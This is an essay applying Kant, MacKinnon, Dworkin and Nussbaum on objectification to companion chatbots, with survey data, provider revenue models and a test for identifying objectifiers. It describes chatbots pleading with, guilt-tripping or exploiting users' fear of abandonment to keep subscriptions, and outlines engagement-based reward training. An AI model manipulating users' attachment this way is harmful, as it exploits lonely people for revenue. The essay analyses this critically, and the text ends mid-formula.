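# Kantian Objectification as a Test for Companion Chatbots

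## Treating a person as a thing, and what companion chatbots are

In moral philosophy, objectification means treating a person as a thing. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. In the 1970s and 1980s two American feminists, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin, used it to explain what they thought pornography does to women. Philosophers have since identified ten kinds of treatment that the word can cover. Companion chatbots are products that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. The idea of objectification may help to explain what, if anything, is wrong with a product that makes people attached to it.

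The Kantian account of objectification fits companion chatbots awkwardly. In the pornography debate, a person with desires treats another person as an object for satisfying them. In a conversation with a companion chatbot, the apparent partner is software and is usually assumed to have no desires. The user does have desires, for company, sympathy and sometimes sex, but may also be the one treated as an object if a company has designed the software to profit from the user's attachment. Kant thought that desire makes people treat others as things, whereas here it may make the person who has it easier to treat as a thing. It therefore takes some care to work out how much of his account still applies.

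### Kant on humanity and appetite

Kant's Formula of Humanity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires each person to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Kant uses "humanity" to mean a person's rational nature, the capacity to set ends, or decide what is worth having, and pursue them by reason. Kant thinks a being with this capacity has dignity, or inner worth, whereas a thing has only the relative worth that comes from somebody wanting it. Papadaki (2007), in *Sexual Objectification*, quotes his later *Metaphysics of Morals*: "Humanity itself is a dignity."

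The Formula forbids using people "merely" as means, which still permits much ordinary use. Using a person means doing something to or with them for an end and intending their presence or participation to serve that end. People do this to each other all day, and the philosopher Leslie Green argues that they must, because they can do so little alone. He adds that people who are old, severely disabled or long out of work often fear that they are no longer of use to anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether consent or shared ends distinguish permitted use from forbidden use.

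In *Duties towards the Body in Respect of Sexual Impulse* (1963), a chapter of the lectures on ethics he gave in the late 1770s, Kant distinguishes wanting someone's work from wanting them sexually. A person who wants another's work may, with their consent, use their hands, their feet and all their powers. Sexual appetite, he thinks, aims at the human being as an object of enjoyment. Love in the full sense, which can accompany this appetite, includes goodwill and pleasure in the other's happiness. Appetite by itself includes neither. Someone who acts from appetite alone may make the loved one miserable, and afterwards drops them "as one casts away a lemon which has been sucked dry". Once a person has become an object of appetite, moral motives stop working, and that person "becomes a thing" and can be treated as one by everyone.

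Kant thinks sexual misconduct is wrong in itself, apart from any harm it causes. He notes that philosophers generally condemn it for the damage it does to the body or the community, but if that were the whole objection, anyone who avoided the damage could do as they pleased. A charge of objectification in his sense can therefore hold even where nobody has shown an injury. This is a large part of its interest for companion chatbots, whose effects on wellbeing are still in dispute. It also means that evidence of harm will not establish the charge.

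In *Objectification* (1995), the starting point for most later discussion, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds Kant's argument that sexual desire leads people to treat each other as things "by no means clear" and tries to rebuild it. On her reading, sexual desire causes very acute sensations in a person's own body, which for a while drive out other thoughts, including respect for the partner's humanity and any concern with what the partner is feeling. A person absorbed in these sensations can see the partner only as a set of useful parts, and the urge for satisfaction keeps them in that state until the act is over. Since both people want satisfaction, each allows the other to treat them this way, and even volunteers for it.

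Most of that is psychology, and it may be wrong. The philosopher Raja Halwani replies that, outside rape, people rarely lose sight of a sexual partner's humanity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does grant Kant a weaker claim, that desire can be strong enough to turn reason into its tool and can undermine a person's capacity to set ends. This claim concerns the person who desires, so it is the part of Kant's account most relevant to a lonely chatbot user.

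However, Kant did not conclude that such a person is an object. Papadaki points out that, in his view, the client in prostitution risks sinking to the level of an animal but does not become a thing. For Kant, people become things when they serve someone else's appetite or offer themselves to serve it. Strong feeling for a chatbot would therefore not be enough to make the user an object. Some other agent would have to treat the user as one.

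Kant's remedy is marriage. He argues that a person is not a thing and so cannot be property, even their own, which means nobody may sell even a tooth. Body and self also form a unity, so whoever has the use of a part has the use of the whole. Prostitution is therefore wrong because it hires out the whole person for money. Concubinage, in which two people satisfy each other without seeking gain but keep the rest of their lives to themselves, is also wrong because each enjoys the whole of the other while holding a right only to a part. Each must instead have a right over the whole person, including their welfare and happiness, and can acquire it only by granting the same right over themselves. In marriage, each spouse becomes the other's property and takes the other as property in return, and so, in Kant's phrase, wins themselves back. Polygamy does not qualify because each of two wives gives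 her whole person but gets a right to only half of the husband.

Few readers today will want spouses to own each other, and Nussbaum remarks that Kant hardly worries about hierarchy inside marriage. She credits the Kant scholar Barbara Herman with finding a better idea in his account. Herman reads the rules of marriage as allowing sexual interest only where each party has accepted obligations for the other's welfare. Kant thought that marriage creates duties that still hold when appetite makes spouses forget respect, not that it makes the appetite itself respectful.

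### Inequality in place of appetite

MacKinnon and Dworkin keep Kant's description of the wrong as instrumental use but discard his explanation of it. MacKinnon takes from Kant the idea that a person's existence is an end in itself, and contrasts this with her claim that "in pornography women exist to the end of male pleasure". Dworkin writes of a human being who becomes "a thing or commodity, bought and sold". Both regard such treatment as an injury to the woman's humanity.

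MacKinnon and Dworkin blame inequality for objectification, whereas Kant blamed the nature of desire. Kant supposed that in a typical sexual act both people are eager to objectify and be objectified at once. MacKinnon and Dworkin see a one-way relation in which a group with power objectifies a group without it. They think desire could be different. Nussbaum finds, in Dworkin's fiction and Dworkin's essays on James Baldwin, lovers who surrender their autonomy for a time without using one another as tools. But MacKinnon and Dworkin argue that in a society built on male dominance, men learn to desire through scenes of domination, many of them supplied by pornography, and women learn to find submission erotic. (MacKinnon also held that men who consume pornography treat the pages themselves as women.) In their view, marriage cannot be the remedy because it is one of the institutions that teach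 people these desires.

In 1983 they proposed a civil rights ordinance that would let women harmed by pornography sue for damages and for a ban on the material that had harmed them. They also gave little weight to performers' consent, arguing that women agree to perform in pornography because they lack other options. MacKinnon wrote that "money is the medium of force and provides the cover of consent."

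The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. Deborah Cameron and Elizabeth Frazer object that, under this theory, men can only copy what they see, not interpret it. Andrew Altman thinks that pornography caters to tastes men already have. Green, Nussbaum and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubt that pornography is the centre of the problem, because television, advertising, fashion and parents send the same message to far more people. Jean Hampton objects instead that Andrea Dworkin confuses women's degraded position in a sexist society with their real worth, which no treatment can lower.

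These replies weaken the claim about pornography's influence more than the claim about power, which is the useful one for chatbots. A company has no sexual appetite, so Kant's mechanism cannot operate in it. But it can have purposes that its users serve, and considerable power over the terms on which they serve them. If inequality can lead to people being treated as things, the objectifier does not need to feel anything.

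### Ten kinds of thing-like treatment

So far, "treating as a thing" has mostly meant using someone as a tool. Nussbaum noticed that people in the debate also meant several other things by it, without distinguishing among these meanings. She listed seven meanings, and in 2009 Rae Langton, a philosopher who has written at length on pornography, added the last three below.

| Feature | The objectifier treats the person as |
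|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for the objectifier's purposes |
| Denial of autonomy | lacking self-determination |
| Inertness | lacking agency, and perhaps activity too |
| Fungibility | interchangeable with others of the same type, or with things of another type |
| Violability | having no boundaries that anyone must respect, so that it is permissible to break in or break up |
| Ownership | something that someone owns and may buy or sell |
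| Denial of subjectivity | something whose experiences and feelings, if any, need not count |
| Reduction to body | identical with a body or its parts |
| Reduction to appearance | mattering mainly for how they look or strike the senses |
| Silencing | unable to speak |

Nussbaum tests her seven features of objectification on actual things. A ballpoint pen has nearly all of them. Its owner may use it, replace it with another and treat it as having no feelings, though breaking it seems a little wasteful. A Monet painting has an owner and no feelings, but it isn't interchangeable with other paintings, and treating it purely as a tool seems a poor attitude. Her word processor is useful because it is not inert. People, too, can be treated in some of these ways but not others. Parents deny small children autonomy without treating them as tools. Factory workers, as Marx describes them, are treated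 as tools and as thoroughly replaceable, but not as inert, because their employer values them for their activity.

The Marx case is the closest on her list to a commercial product. She remarks more generally that using someone as an instrument does not entail ignoring their feelings, since the purpose may require close attention to them. So a business that studies what its customers enjoy may still regard them only as instruments.

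Nussbaum calls objectification "a relatively loose cluster-term". People sometimes apply it when only one feature is present, but more often when several are, and she declines to say which combinations suffice. Of these features, autonomy excludes the most, since anyone who treats a person as autonomous can hardly also treat them as a tool, as property or as something without feelings that count. Instrumentality, or treating a person as a tool, tends to have the worst consequences. Once a slaveholder regards a human being as a tool, it becomes hard to explain why beating the slave would be wrong, except that it damages the tool. Regarding someone as a tool doesn't logically entail accepting such violence, but people easily move from one to the other.

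According to Nussbaum, Kant, MacKinnon and Dworkin share a concept of objectification whose core is instrumentality, together with denial of autonomy and denial of subjectivity. Objectifiers want to dictate how the other person behaves, to ensure their own satisfaction, and stop asking what that person thinks or feels. Kant shows little interest in the rest of Nussbaum's list. Dworkin moves from this core to violation and ownership, and Nussbaum objects that Dworkin treats the move as automatic.

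Some kinds of treatment on the list are acceptable in some circumstances. Nussbaum gives the example of lying in bed with her lover and using his stomach as a pillow. She is using his body as an instrument, but there is nothing wrong with this if he has consented (or is asleep and she reasonably believes he would not mind), it does not hurt him, and she generally treats him as more than a pillow in their relationship. The last condition means that a single moment, looked at alone, may not show whether the treatment is wrong. She makes a similar point with a man's remark to a woman leaving for an important interview, that she could "just send them some pictures". From an acquaintance, it is almost certainly an insult. From a lover who belittles her work, it is worse, but from one who plainly respects her work, it may be a compliment. "Context is everything," Nussbaum writes, and that context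 includes the history between the two people and the social inequality around them.

Several philosophers think Nussbaum has made the concept too wide. Papadaki objected in a 2010 article that, if one feature can be enough, people objectify nearly everyone they meet, including taxi drivers. If the same word covers both taking a taxi and abusing a sleeping woman, it may become less useful for condemning the abuse. Halwani would restrict the term to conduct, excluding mere ways of seeing someone, and would say that Nussbaum's benign cases involve no objectification. Nancy Bauer doubts that any list of criteria can capture objectification because, in her view, the term makes sense only within a feminist way of looking at the world, and people who share that outlook will recognise objectification when they meet it.

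Bauer's position is hard to use for anyone who has to give reasons to a company or a regulator, while Nussbaum's list at least lets two people who disagree about a product find out where they disagree. Papadaki's worry is fair, but it is mainly an objection to treating a match with the list as proof of wrongdoing. A match shows that someone has treated a person in a thing-like way. Whether they wronged the person depends on the surrounding relationship and on whether they used the person merely as a means.

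### Companion chatbots and the people who talk to them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, emphasizes a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas a session with a general assistant such as ChatGPT ends after it answers a question. Replika, one of the oldest companion chatbots, lets users name their companion, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. It also remembers earlier conversations and takes voice calls. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, uses the broader term "Social AI" for systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, and sorts them by persona: some let users choose the personality, some have a fixed one, often a character from fiction, and some imitate real people, living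 or dead.

Shevlin adds a category of indirect cases, in which people use a tutoring app, a therapy app or a general assistant for company, although its makers intended something else. He put ChatGPT in this category, partly because nobody marketed it as a friend and partly because it could not remember enough of a long relationship. The second reason has weakened now that general assistants keep memories across conversations.

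How people use the products blurs the line further. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Some people in both groups had formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a combination the researchers call bounded personhood. The study shows that people can bond with a chatbot while knowing that it is software. It cannot show how common such attachments are, because the participants were heavy users, many of them recruited from online groups devoted to the chatbots.

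Estimates of how many people have companions of this kind vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey conducted in February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults directly what they use chatbots for. Four percent of adults (8% of chatbot users) said they use them for companionship. Ten percent use them for emotional support or advice, and 3% use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI versions of fictional and famous characters.

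The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much larger figure, classing 27% of internet-using adults in the United States as "AI companion users". YouGov interviewed 4,268 people for the survey in May, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. The definition includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these is to amuse or entertain oneself, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those who turned to AI when lonely therefore make up about 5% of internet-using adults, so the two surveys nearly agree on companionship in the narrow sense.

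A third poll falls between them. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of 1,000 US adults had tried a companion app and that 8% called themselves frequent users. The 35% is well above Pew's 3% for Character.AI, perhaps because some respondents were thinking of ChatGPT. All three surveys left out teenagers.

The Elon figures are more useful for describing the group, which is mostly under 50. Thirty-six percent of internet users aged 18 to 29 qualify, as do 38% of those aged 30 to 49, compared with 17% and 14% in the two older brackets. Of the group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, so much of this activity probably takes place on products not sold as companions. Thirty-one percent consider their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36%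 said they would not miss it at all. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

### How providers earn money

The provider of a companion chatbot, meaning the company that trains, configures or operates it, usually depends on small payments from a minority of users. Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026) describes one example, Maoxiang, a companion app that the Chinese technology company ByteDance launched in March 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, Maoxiang earned more revenue than any other generative AI app on Chinese iPhones, including ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, which has over 200 million users a day. Maoxiang has had between one and two million users a month for most of its life, but they spend longer in the app, 14.8 minutes a day on average. A subscription costs 25 yuan a month, a little under $4. Users can also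 buy a virtual currency called cat food, at 100 units to the yuan, and pay for further chapters of a story. iPhone purchases have passed $22 million since the launch, not counting Android or advertising revenue.

However, computing costs for companion apps rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), which reports that Character.AI has filed for Chapter 11 protection. Huxiu reports that the company still had about 12 million users when it filed and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its computing bill once reached $10 million in a month, while subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million.

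Engagement means measured use, such as messages sent, session length, return visits and renewals, and it differs from income. A provider loses money on a user who talks for three hours a night and never pays. It profits from attachment only when that leads to a renewal, a purchase or an ad view, so anyone judging a product needs to know which of these the provider is after. A commentator in Huxiu infers from prices and usage that people keep paying for ByteDance's Maoxiang app because they have already put time and feeling into their characters. The article mentions one user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. The inference leaves open whether ByteDance built the app to work that way.

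## Deciding who is treating whom as an object

Objectification involves an objectifier and a person whom the objectifier treats as a thing. With companion chatbots, it is easy to accuse the wrong objectifier. A user who complains that "it used me" might mean the character, the software behind it or the company that runs both, and each accusation requires different evidence. The first step of the test is therefore to identify which of four possible pairs the charge concerns.

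| Possible objectifier | Possible object | What the charge would require |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | The user | Software can have ends, and this software intends the user to serve one of them |
| The provider | The user | A company, or people in it, have an end that they intend users to serve |
| The user | The chatbot | The chatbot is someone, since nobody can objectify a mere thing |
| The user | A real person whom the chatbot imitates | What the user does with the imitation is also a way of treating that person |

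The last two pairs concern the user's conduct. Nussbaum points out that treating things as objects is not objectification, so a user who bullies a chatbot objectifies it only if it is more than a thing. Someone who builds a companion from a former partner's messages may wrong the former partner, whether or not the chatbot is more than a thing. These questions can wait until it is clear whether anyone is treating the user as an object.

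### The chatbot as objectifier

Kant's explanation of objectification, as Nussbaum reconstructs it, depends on sensations that drive out respect for the other person. Software that feels nothing has no such sensations, and it never had any respect to lose. When a chatbot of this kind writes that it cannot bear to be apart from a user, it is describing an appetite it does not have.

A chatbot without any appetite might still use someone, since using a person requires only having an end and intending the person to help serve it. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* show why the intention matters. A runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing has not used the stranger. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony has an end, but has not used the spectator, who plays no part in achieving it.

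Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that software has neither. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are partly like this, since they perform some human functions, with serious effects on people, and feel nothing. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but she argues that the weight of the bags is only part of its instructions and not a reason for it to help, because it has no desire to relieve the person and no idea what aching arms feel like. An algorithm also cannot judge the objective its makers gave it. For-profit colleges in the United States have found customers with algorithms that look for people in the poorest postcodes who click on ads for payday loans. Those algorithms cannot question whether it is right to prey on such people,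 or quit. Véliz concludes that beings without feelings cannot value anything, and that algorithms depend on outside input for their goals.

If she is right, a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay does not want the user to stay, and any end the pleading serves belongs to someone other than the chatbot.

However, Véliz sets out to prove that algorithms are not moral agents, which is more than this argument needs. A toddler who climbs on his father to reach a biscuit uses his father, although nobody holds toddlers morally responsible. So a chatbot's lack of moral understanding does not settle whether it can use people. The important part of her case is the claim that software has no desires, which is also the part most open to dispute.

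### Goals without feelings

Véliz's examples from 2021 include programs that select job candidates, play chess or estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime. She writes that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. That no longer describes language models very well, because they often change course when a user offers a reason, and they can pursue an assigned goal through a long task, making plans and revising the ones that fail. Véliz also considers the idea that advanced systems will have "drives", such as to protect themselves or acquire resources. She thinks the word is misleading because it suggests the felt pull that moves humans, when the system is only doing what its designers built it to do, perhaps by means they did not expect. This is a fair answer to the claim that a persistent model must care about its goal, but it is much less effective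 against the weaker claim that the model has a goal.

Even if the weaker claim is true, it doesn't follow that a particular companion chatbot has the goal of keeping its user. A chatbot might produce the same plea at every goodbye out of habit, much as a shop assistant says "have a nice day". Flexibility would be better evidence of a goal. If the user ignores the plea and the chatbot tries guilt, then promises a surprise, and stops once the user agrees to stay, its messages look like means to an end. Even then, the goal may have come from the provider's instructions, in which case the provider has it too.

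In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disputes the assumption that desires require feelings. According to a popular view in philosophy, a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Wanting the marker need not feel like anything, and her further desire to share her knowledge may have no particular feel either. Intentions seem to require feeling even less, since intending to do something is largely having a plan to do it. Semler allows that Thea's chain of desires might end in a feeling of fulfilment. A critic could say that she wants the marker only because she is the kind of being to whom something ultimately matters.

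Semler's functional view is the more plausible one on the narrow question of whether software can use someone. When people decide whether a man used his friend, they look at what he planned and did, and hardly ask what the planning felt like. But applying this view to a chatbot would require showing that it contains a state that functions as a desire for the user's company, and affectionate text is poor evidence of one. Semler doesn't claim that current products have such a state. The paper excludes simple chatbots from moral agency and predicts that genuine artificial moral agents will take a long time to develop.

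If a chatbot did have such a state, it could use and objectify its user. It would deserve blame only if it could also understand and respond to moral reasons. List (2021), in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, tentatively argues that some AI systems, like companies, might meet the conditions for responsibility. Véliz worries that holding algorithms responsible would let the people who design and commission them escape blame, and she notes that locking a robot in a cell punishes nobody. Her worry is reasonable, but bad consequences of calling software an agent don't show that it isn't one. Blaming one party also doesn't have to excuse another. If a firm sends out a salesman to prey on lonely people, both the firm and the salesman use them. Likewise, blaming the chatbot should not weaken the case against its provider.

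Other writers think that a machine can treat people as objects without having any goals. In the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project's *Automated epistemic objectification in healthcare* (2024), Giorgia Pozzi imagines a system that recommends a treatment contrary to a patient's values. If the patient can't supply those values and get a new recommendation, Pozzi argues, the system may reduce them to an object of medical action when they should be contributing to the decision. A doctor could overrule the system, but might depend on it in practice or have nothing better to suggest.

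A student essay by van der Gun and Guest (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader process, non-intentional dehumanisation, which they say can occur even when a system works perfectly and serves a good purpose. In their medical example, electronic records may help doctors cure more people, while advice is based on groups of similar patients and the individual gets less attention. They distinguish between people who use such a system and the "used-upon", to whom others apply it, but the user of a companion chatbot can be both.

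Pozzi's case is hypothetical and neither work is about companions, but both identify something that the argument about desires leaves out. Of the ten features, only instrumentality refers to the objectifier's purposes. A system can silence people or override their choices simply because of how somebody set it up. A companion might keep bringing up a user's dead husband after she has asked it to stop, because the provider gave her no way to delete a memory. This may well amount to treating her as a thing, but it cannot show that anyone used her, because using someone takes an intention. The people who set the system up or left it that way are responsible for it.

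### The provider as objectifier

Commercial purpose can replace appetite as the cause of objectification, because a company can make decisions without respect for its users even when nobody is carried away by desire. Suppose a provider releases whichever version of its chatbot brings back the most users. Each employee may be considerate, yet the users' own interests play no part in the choice. Commercial purpose also lasts longer than appetite. Kant's lover drops the loved one once satisfied, but a subscription business has good reason to keep its users content so that they return next month.

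A commercial purpose proves little on its own, since any provider that charges for its product uses its users, and using people is not wrong in itself. For companion chatbots, it matters more whether the provider intends users' attachment, and not only their money, to serve its purpose. If it does, the provider may be objectifying its users, although that alone does not make its conduct wrong.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger would require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that objectifiers treat someone as an object for satisfying their desire, force that person to have the properties they want, and believe that the person has those properties by nature. She was thinking of men who make women submissive and then believe that women are submissive by nature. Langton adds that such a belief can be partly true, because those who hold it have the power to make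 the world match it. A provider could behave similarly if it designed a chatbot to make people dependent and then defended itself by saying that lonely people are naturally dependent.

Haslanger's conditions are too demanding for judging a product, though. They require the provider to believe that users are dependent by nature, so a provider that knew its design had produced the dependence would escape the charge. A definition that excuses such a provider is not much use to a regulator. "Force" is also a strong word for what an app does to adults who can delete it. It makes more sense to treat a provider's claims about what users are naturally like as a reason to look harder at its design.

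All this assumes that a company can intend things. List holds that corporations, courts and states can function as goal-directed agents over and above their individual members. On a standard account, an agent keeps track of how things are, has some motivation about how they should be, and acts to make them that way. A provider fits this description if it measures how many users leave, sets a target for how many should stay, and adjusts the chatbot until it reaches the target. The provider can keep that target even after the manager who proposed it has left.

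Véliz's argument against algorithms does not transfer easily to companies. As Semler notes, a company is not conscious as a group, but it has conscious members. They can understand what it is like to be lonely and can object to a plan on those grounds. Anyone who still doubts that groups are agents can direct the charge at the people who set the target and approved the changes instead of at the company. In practice, the evidence will be much the same, namely the targets, product test results and records of who decided what to release.

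### Behaviour that nobody chose

Sometimes a chatbot will plead with departing users even though there is no such target, because training can reward a habit that no employee asked for. Feminist writers have met a similar difficulty. The philosopher Sandra Bartky wrote that the power pressing women to look feminine belongs to "everyone and yet no one in particular", since parents, teachers, partners and the media all contribute. She still called the result objectification. But a provider, unlike these scattered contributors, can retrain or withdraw its model.

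In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) base responsibility on this kind of control. They start from a modest duty of care, under which people are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and prevented. They then compare chatbots with novels and video games. Reports of suicides among young men followed Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), but Goethe could not alter the copies that readers already had or control how they read them. Game developers can watch for patterns in how people play and issue updates. Chatbot companies can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. For example, the paper reports that Replika reduced its chatbots' capacity for erotic role play after noticing that the chatbots had sexually harassed users. A chatbot company is therefore more responsible than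 a novelist for the effects of its product, even though it has less control over each sentence.

Voinea and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to blur fiction and reality. This is their reply to the objection that users share responsibility because they help write the conversations. A chatbot that tells a user how much it missed them yesterday draws on the expectation that people should respond to those who care about them. A company that builds such a product can foresee that some users will become too involved, even if it cannot predict which ones. Voinea and colleagues concede that some risks are unforeseeable and that automated monitoring often misses sarcasm and context.

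This is a convincing account of who is responsible for harm, but it does not establish that the company used anyone. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will also be hurt, does not thereby use the bystanders. Likewise, a provider that should have noticed its chatbot's pleading, but didn't, has been careless with its users and has not thereby used them.

The assessment changes once the provider learns about the pleading. If it keeps the pleading because users who receive it are more likely to renew, it now intends their attachment to bring in revenue, so it is using them, even though it never set out to. If it keeps the pleading only because retraining would be expensive, it is knowingly neglecting them, not using them. It may still be treating them as things, since it gives their feelings no weight. An assessor should therefore find out when the provider first learned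 of the behaviour and what reasons its staff gave for leaving it in.

When a chatbot's character was written by another user, that writer is another possible objectifier. Nussbaum borrows the literary critic Wayne Booth's distinction between a story's narrator and characters, the outlook of the text as a whole, and the real author. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, a father and daughter view their spouses as antiques in a collection, but Nussbaum reads the novel as criticising them for it. A possessive character is therefore weak evidence that its writer objectifies people. This defence is weaker for someone who writes a chatbot character than for a novelist, because the character speaks to a real person, who may take its possessiveness seriously.

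Sometimes the person talking to a chatbot also wrote its character. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customised ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo and asked for him to be "dominant, possessive, and protective". Her request is enough to explain Leo's possessiveness. If a stranger had written Leo for other people to talk to, we would need to ask what the stranger hoped to gain and what the platform did with Leo.

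### Naming the objectifier

An assessor can work through these considerations in the following order.

1. Name the person who may be the object. If the only candidate is the chatbot or someone it imitates, the question is about the user's conduct, and the remaining steps do not apply.
2. Describe the suspect behaviour in a sentence, such as "it pleads when people say goodbye". List everyone who could have caused or stopped it, including whoever trained the model, wrote the character and runs the service.
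3. Ask what each of them was trying to achieve, and whether they intended the user's attachment to help. Anyone who did is a candidate objectifier, and there may be several.
4. Ask the same about the chatbot only if it changes tactics to keep the user. If it seems to have a goal of its own, add it to the list without removing anyone.
5. If nobody had such an intention, ask who could have foreseen the behaviour and changed it. Accuse them of carelessness, or of setting up a system that treats people in a thing-like way, but not of using anyone.

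The three products below are invented.

A company sells a companion chatbot called Mira by subscription for $12 a month. On the last day of a subscription, Mira writes that she is frightened of being alone. Nobody at the company wrote the line or asked for it. Then an analyst discovers that users who receive it renew more often, and the company decides to leave it in. Mira sends everyone the same message and never follows it up, so the software shows little sign of having a goal. The company, however, may be treating users as objects from the day it decided to keep the line. Before then, the worst charge against it is that it failed to check what its product was saying.

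A student writes a jealous vampire to entertain people and posts him on a free platform, where 40,000 people talk to him. The platform sells advertising and promotes characters according to how many minutes people spend with them. The student gains nothing if people become attached, so he is not a candidate for objectifying them. The platform did not write the jealousy, but promoting characters this way shows that it intends people's time to serve its revenue. Showing that it also intends their attachment to serve its revenue would take further evidence, such as evidence that its staff knew jealous characters kept people talking. If the platform paid writers by the message and the student instructed the vampire to make people feel guilty for leaving, he and the platform could both be objectifiers.

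A widower downloads a free model, writes his own companion character and runs it on his computer. The developer sees none of his messages, earns nothing from them and cannot change his copy. The developer's position is close to Goethe's, so on Voinea and colleagues' reasoning its responsibility would lie mainly in what it did before release. Perhaps it had originally trained the model to plead with its own subscribers so that they would keep paying, and the widower's copy still pleads. In that case the developer may have used those subscribers, but the widower's attachment serves none of its purposes.

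The remaining question is whether the widower objectifies himself. Kant thought people could treat themselves merely as means, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is difficult to see how his examples, such as lying, show this. Bartky also thought the objectifier and the objectified could be the same person, but she had in mind women who learn to see their own bodies as a watching man would. The widower isn't seeing himself as someone else would. He is using his own capacity for attachment to get company, much as people in Papadaki's example use themselves to prepare a meal. If the companion leaves him lonelier, it has harmed him without anyone objectifying him.

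## Finding out whether the product uses people's attachment

After identifying the provider as a possible objectifier, the assessor takes the second step of the test, which is to find out whether the provider uses its users' attachment. It does so only if that attachment is part of how it plans to make money. Making money from customers who are fond of a product, as many companies do, is not enough.

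### What counts as using a person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's 2013 definition of using someone. It means deliberately doing something to or with that person for one's own end, and intending the person's presence or participation to help achieve that end. Kerstein's 2009 version lacked the second condition, so under it, the usher wrongly counted as using the spectator. The runner who enjoys a stranger's singing doesn't meet the first condition, because she does nothing to the singer.

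Providers can be in either position. A company that sells a chess app may discover that some subscribers have grown fond of the computer opponent. If it does nothing about this except collect their fees, it resembles the runner. A company that removes a romantic feature to satisfy an app store may hurt its attached users badly, but their attachment doesn't help it satisfy the store, so it resembles the usher.

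People can use each other's emotions as well as their bodies or knowledge. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a politician uses constituents' fear of crime to win support for spending on law enforcement. A provider uses attachment in much the same way if it shapes a chatbot's replies so that users will bond with the chatbot, and counts on that bond to get them to renew their subscriptions.

A provider can foresee users' attachment without using it. For example, it might make its chatbot kinder because users found it cold, and expect that some of them will fall in love with it. To tell whether a provider uses the attachment or only foresees it, an assessor can ask whether the provider's plan would still make sense if nobody became attached. If it would, the attachment is probably a side effect.

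Kerstein's definition is broad enough that a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life is using him, which the philosopher Derek Parfit found implausible. It also implies that a provider uses attachment when it encourages a bond so that a depressed user will keep up with helpful exercises. This breadth is tolerable because using a person is not wrong in itself.

### Using someone's data

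The encyclopedia leaves open whether using information derived from a person, such as their social media activity, counts as using the person. The question is hard to avoid with companion chatbots, because providers can train them on users' conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, for example, presents a training method in which a reply's score depends on what the system knows of the user's long-term history.

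On Kerstein's definition, whether a provider uses the person its data came from depends largely on what it does to that person. Suppose it trains a model on the messages of a woman who deleted her account a year ago. She may have a good complaint about privacy, but it is hard to say that the provider is using her, because it is acting only on a record of her. In a live test, by contrast, the provider gives some users a new version of the chatbot and needs them to react to it, so it uses them as test subjects, though often harmlessly.

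The most troubling case is when the provider uses a person's data against them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how this could happen to someone who keeps discussing a personal conflict with a chatbot. Agreeable replies encourage the user to return and disclose more. The system may then reuse those details without the user's permission and exploit them to narrow the user's choices towards a hidden goal. If a companion chatbot detects that a man fears abandonment and brings it up whenever his subscription is about to lapse, the data is just a way of using him.

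### How attachment optimisation works

Attachment optimisation means selecting or training a chatbot's behaviour because it makes users bond with the chatbot and so raises engagement. Companies have published methods for raising engagement, and the same methods would work for attachment.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The process begins with signals from users. Those Meta tried include whether the user writes again within ten minutes and whether the user reacts with a heart or a thumbs-up. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such a signal from the conversation so far and a proposed reply. Its prediction becomes the reply's score.

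Next, they tune the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to choose the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

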